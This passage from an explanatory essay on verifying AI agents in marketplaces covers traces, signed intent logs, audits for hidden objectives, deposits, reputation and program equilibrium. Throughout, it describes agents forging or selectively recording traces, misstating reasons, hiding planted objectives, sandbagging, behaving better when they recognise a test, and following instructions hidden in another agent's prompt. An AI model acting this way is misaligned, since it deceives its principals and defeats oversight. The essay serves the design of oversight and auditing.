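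Mnemom warns in its documentation that "Verified does NOT equal safe" and that "An agent can produce perfect traces while acting against its principal's interests." A trace that passes is consistent with the card, but the card may contain poor rules, and the trace may be inaccurate.

The main reason to doubt a trace is that the agent's own side produces it. The software records only some decision points, so a script that sends the seller's customer list to an advertiser every night may not appear in the trace. An agent that types an address into a delivery calculator can truthfully record the step as `fill_form`, which doesn't show that it shared an address. The model may also give reasons that didn't determine its choice, as the poker agents did when they quoted a rule and then misapplied it. Jiang and colleagues warn that attackers can suppress, forge or select the observations that a monitor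 relies on, and that "a malicious hop will not honestly validate itself".

A trace is therefore better evidence against an agent than for it. An operator has little reason to invent a breach, so a trace that shows one is probably accurate. A clean trace is more convincing when it agrees with records that the operator doesn't control, such as the broker's copy of the messages or the payment company's receipts. But for the promise about the address, the only other record may be with the advertiser who bought the address.

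Mnemom's Agent Integrity Protocol has a second model read the agent's reasoning between turns, rather than waiting for a trace. Mnemom acknowledges that sophisticated adversarial text can fool the second model, and that the method doesn't work with models whose reasoning is hidden.

### Logging the intention before the action

With Sato's Intent Declaration Primitive, the agent has to state its reasons before it knows how the action will turn out, and it doesn't keep the log. For each action, the process runs as follows:

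1. The agent submits its declaration to the enforcement component along with the request to act.
2. The component checks the declaration's format, signs it and adds it to the log.
3. The component applies its policy and either permits the action, refuses it or refers it to a human.
4. If the component permits the action, the action runs and the component logs the result.
5. The component compares the requested action with the one that ran, and logs whether they match.

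The last step compares only the names of the actions. Suppose the seller's agent requests `message:send`, gives its goal as "ask the courier for a delivery time", and then sends the buyer's address to an advertiser. The requested and performed actions are both `message:send`, so the log records a match. Because the same component receives the request and controls what runs, a mismatch is more likely to reveal a technical fault or tampering than a lie.

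Under the heading "IDP as Declaration, Not Proof", Sato accepts that a compromised agent may misstate its reasoning. If an investigator later finds the message to the advertiser, however, the log contains a signed false statement made before the message was sent. An ordinary trace is weaker evidence because the agent could have written it afterwards to excuse what it did.

How far anyone can trust the log depends on where the enforcement component runs. The draft defines three levels:

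| Level | Where the component runs | What stops the agent from suppressing entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a library or plug-in, possibly inside the agent's own process | No firm guarantee, so Sato recommends sending copies to a separate transparency log |
| 2 | In a separate process or container | The agent's process can't reach the signing key |
| 3 | In protected hardware | The hardware guards the key and can prove which code is running |

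At the first two levels, the operator may still control both the agent and the component, so these logs protect an honest operator from its agent better than they protect a buyer from a dishonest operator.

The draft describes its test for overconfident agents in three incompatible ways. Suppose an agent makes ten declarations, eight of them with a confidence of at least 0.8, and the component refuses or refers four of the ten, including two of the confident ones. The default threshold for a warning is 0.40.

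| Passage in the draft | Calculation | Warning? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Confident declarations ÷ refusals and referrals = 8/4 = 2 | Yes |
| The formula in the log entry | Refusals and referrals ÷ confident declarations = 4/8 = 0.5 | Yes |
| The explanation | Share of confident declarations refused or referred = 2/8 = 0.25 | No |

Sato presumably intends what the explanation describes. Under the rule as written, an agent with eight confident declarations and one refusal would score 8, so a better record would produce a worse score. Even the version in the explanation measures only how often the component let the agent act, not whether those actions turned out well.

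### Looking for a hidden objective

An auditor can also examine the model itself for a goal that its developer or operator hasn't disclosed. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether this is possible in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it predicted would be rated highly by reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. For instance, the model had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate even where it didn't belong.

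Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three searched the training data, probed the model's internal activity and used prompts that drew out revealing answers. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model messages and had no access to its weights or training data. A buyer's agent or an outside broker usually has the same limited access.

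People can't investigate every agent in a marketplace by hand, but Anthropic has built agents that can investigate other models. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single auditing agent found a model's hidden objective in about 13 percent of attempts. The success rate rose to 42 percent when another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery and secret political loyalties. The models did not disclose these behaviours when asked directly. The success of an audit depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and audits succeeded less often when they had also trained the model to resist questioning. Some tools that revealed useful evidence on their own didn't help an auditing agent reach the right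 answer. The success rate from one of these studies is therefore a poor estimate of how often audits would succeed on an unfamiliar agent.

These researchers planted the objectives, and the four teams in the first study examined only one model, which did have a hidden objective. Their success is weak evidence about how often an audit would wrongly flag a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) included both models trained to hide their abilities and models that weren't, and its auditors couldn't reliably tell them apart.

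A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. Newer models may well be better at this.

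### What a passed audit is worth

Suppose 1,000 agents promise not to pass on addresses. Of these, 900 keep the promise and 100 break it. An audit flags 80 percent of the breakers, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the keepers. Then 855 keepers and 20 breakers pass, so the chance that an agent with a pass keeps its promise is:

855 / (855 + 20) = 97.7 percent

If the breakers behave well under audit, and the auditor flags only 20 percent of them, 80 breakers pass instead:

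855 / (855 + 80) = 91.4 percent

Without an audit, a randomly chosen agent has a 10 percent chance of breaking its promise. That chance falls to 2.3 percent for an agent that passes the first audit, but only to 8.6 percent for one that passes the second. A flag from the second audit is also less informative. Of the 125 agents flagged by the first audit, 80 (64 percent) break their promises, compared with 20 of the 65 (31 percent) flagged by the second. A broker that banned every agent flagged by the second audit would therefore mostly ban honest ones.

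Repeating the audit helps if its mistakes are independent. At the 80 percent detection rate, an agent that passed twice would then have a 99.5 percent chance of being a keeper. But a breaker that recognised the first test will probably recognise a second one like it, so changing the test is more useful than repeating it.

The calculation also assumes that the broker audits everyone. Suppose instead that audits are voluntary, and that all 100 breakers apply because they need the certificate, but only half the keepers do. Under the weaker audit, about 428 keepers and 80 breakers get certificates. A certified agent then has only an 84 percent chance of keeping its promise, compared with 96 percent for an agent without a certificate. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which Benjamin Edelman found a similar pattern among websites. Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be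 untrustworthy as sites without it.

### Making false declarations costly

A penalty can deter breaches even when audits miss many of them. One option is to have the seller leave a deposit with the broker, which keeps the money if an audit flags the seller. Suppose a seller can earn 2 dollars by selling an address. With the better audit, doing so raises its chance of losing the deposit from 5 to 80 percent, so the deposit deters it if:

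(0.80 − 0.05) × deposit > 2, so the deposit must exceed 2.67 dollars

With the weaker audit, cheating raises the chance of losing the deposit only from 5 to 20 percent, so the deposit has to exceed 13.33 dollars. Honest sellers still lose it 5 percent of the time, and their average cost rises from about 13 cents to 67 cents. These amounts are for a single address. Deterring a seller that can sell 10,000 addresses at once takes a much larger deposit, and the broker has to hold it for as long as a sale might take to be discovered.

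Escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's payment until delivery, protects a buyer well if a laptop never arrives. It doesn't help if the seller promises not to sell the buyer's address, because the seller has already been paid by the time it breaks that promise. Chan and colleagues also discuss smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that release money automatically when a condition is met. Such a program needs a reliable digital source to establish whether the condition has been met, and no such source would record a private sale of addresses.

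A seller's reputation works like a deposit built up over time. Paul Resnick and colleagues sold matched vintage postcards on eBay through an established account and several new ones, and reported in *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006) that buyers would pay 8.1 percent more to the established seller. On a 500-dollar laptop, that would be about 40 dollars. A shop with hundreds of future sales would want to protect that premium, but someone selling her only laptop doesn't have that incentive.

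A seller with a bad record can also start again under a new name. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which links an agent to a legally recognised person or company. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the seller's identity and reveal it only if needed, for example by a court. This still creates some risk, because the intermediary may leak the data and some people have good reasons to stay anonymous.

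Liability becomes a realistic threat once a buyer can identify the seller. A signed declaration shows what the seller promised, and a log can show what its agent did. But the buyer has to discover the breach first, and few people would sue over a single leaked address. A regulator or marketplace can act on many small complaints together. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents themselves report incidents, though rivals could flood such a system with false reports.

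They also discuss tools for reversing an agent's actions. These suit payments better than disclosures, because a bank can return money but an advertiser that has been given an address will still know it. Easy reversals may also make operators less careful, because someone else bears the cost of a mistake. An insurer could limit this by making the operator pay part of each loss, and could base its premiums on how often human supervisors reject the agent's actions.

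### Agents that read each other's programs

In theory, agents could do without penalties if each could read how the other makes decisions. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In the joint project from earlier, Susan and Roberto each do better by slacking, whatever the other does. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one slacks, that one gets 8.

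Now suppose they submit programs that choose for them, and each program can read the other's text. Susan submits this one:

```
if partner_program == this_program:
    work_hard()
else:
    slack()
```

If Roberto submits the same program, both work hard and get 7. If he submits anything else, Susan's program slacks, and he gets at most 6. Neither can gain by switching, so both work hard even though they play only once and nobody enforces a promise.

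This program is very brittle, because an extra space in Roberto's version would make both programs slack. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld proposes a program that responds to its partner's behaviour instead of its text. With a small probability, say 5 percent, it works hard regardless of its partner. Otherwise it simulates how the partner's program would respond to it and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other in turn until one simulation works hard unconditionally. Each earlier simulation copies that choice, so both programs work hard. If Roberto's program always slacks, it gets 8 in 5 percent of cases and 6 in the rest, an average of 6.10, which is less than the 7 it would get if both worked hard.

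A language model is much harder to use in this way. Its decision procedure includes billions of numerical weights, the operator's prompt, its tools and the conversation so far. Nobody can reliably tell from reading the weights whether the agent will keep an address private, so the verification objection of the 1990s still applies even when everything is open to inspection. Simulation does not require understanding the weights, but at 5 percent the chain runs through 20 programs on average, and each would be a complete run of a language model. Companies also rarely share their models. If the seller did hand over a working copy of its agent, the buyer could bargain with the copy repeatedly and discover the 450-dollar minimum.

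The buyer would also need proof that the program it read is the one the seller is running, which calls for protected hardware like that in the third level of Sato's draft. And a language model that reads another agent's prompt might follow instructions hidden in it.

The models could avoid these problems by writing short programs to carry out the sensitive part of a deal. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs that could read their opponents' code. For the laptop, the two agents could agree on a program that runs on the marketplace's server, takes the buyer's address, gets a quote from the courier and returns only the price to the seller. Both sides can read a program that short, and the seller never receives an address to pass on.
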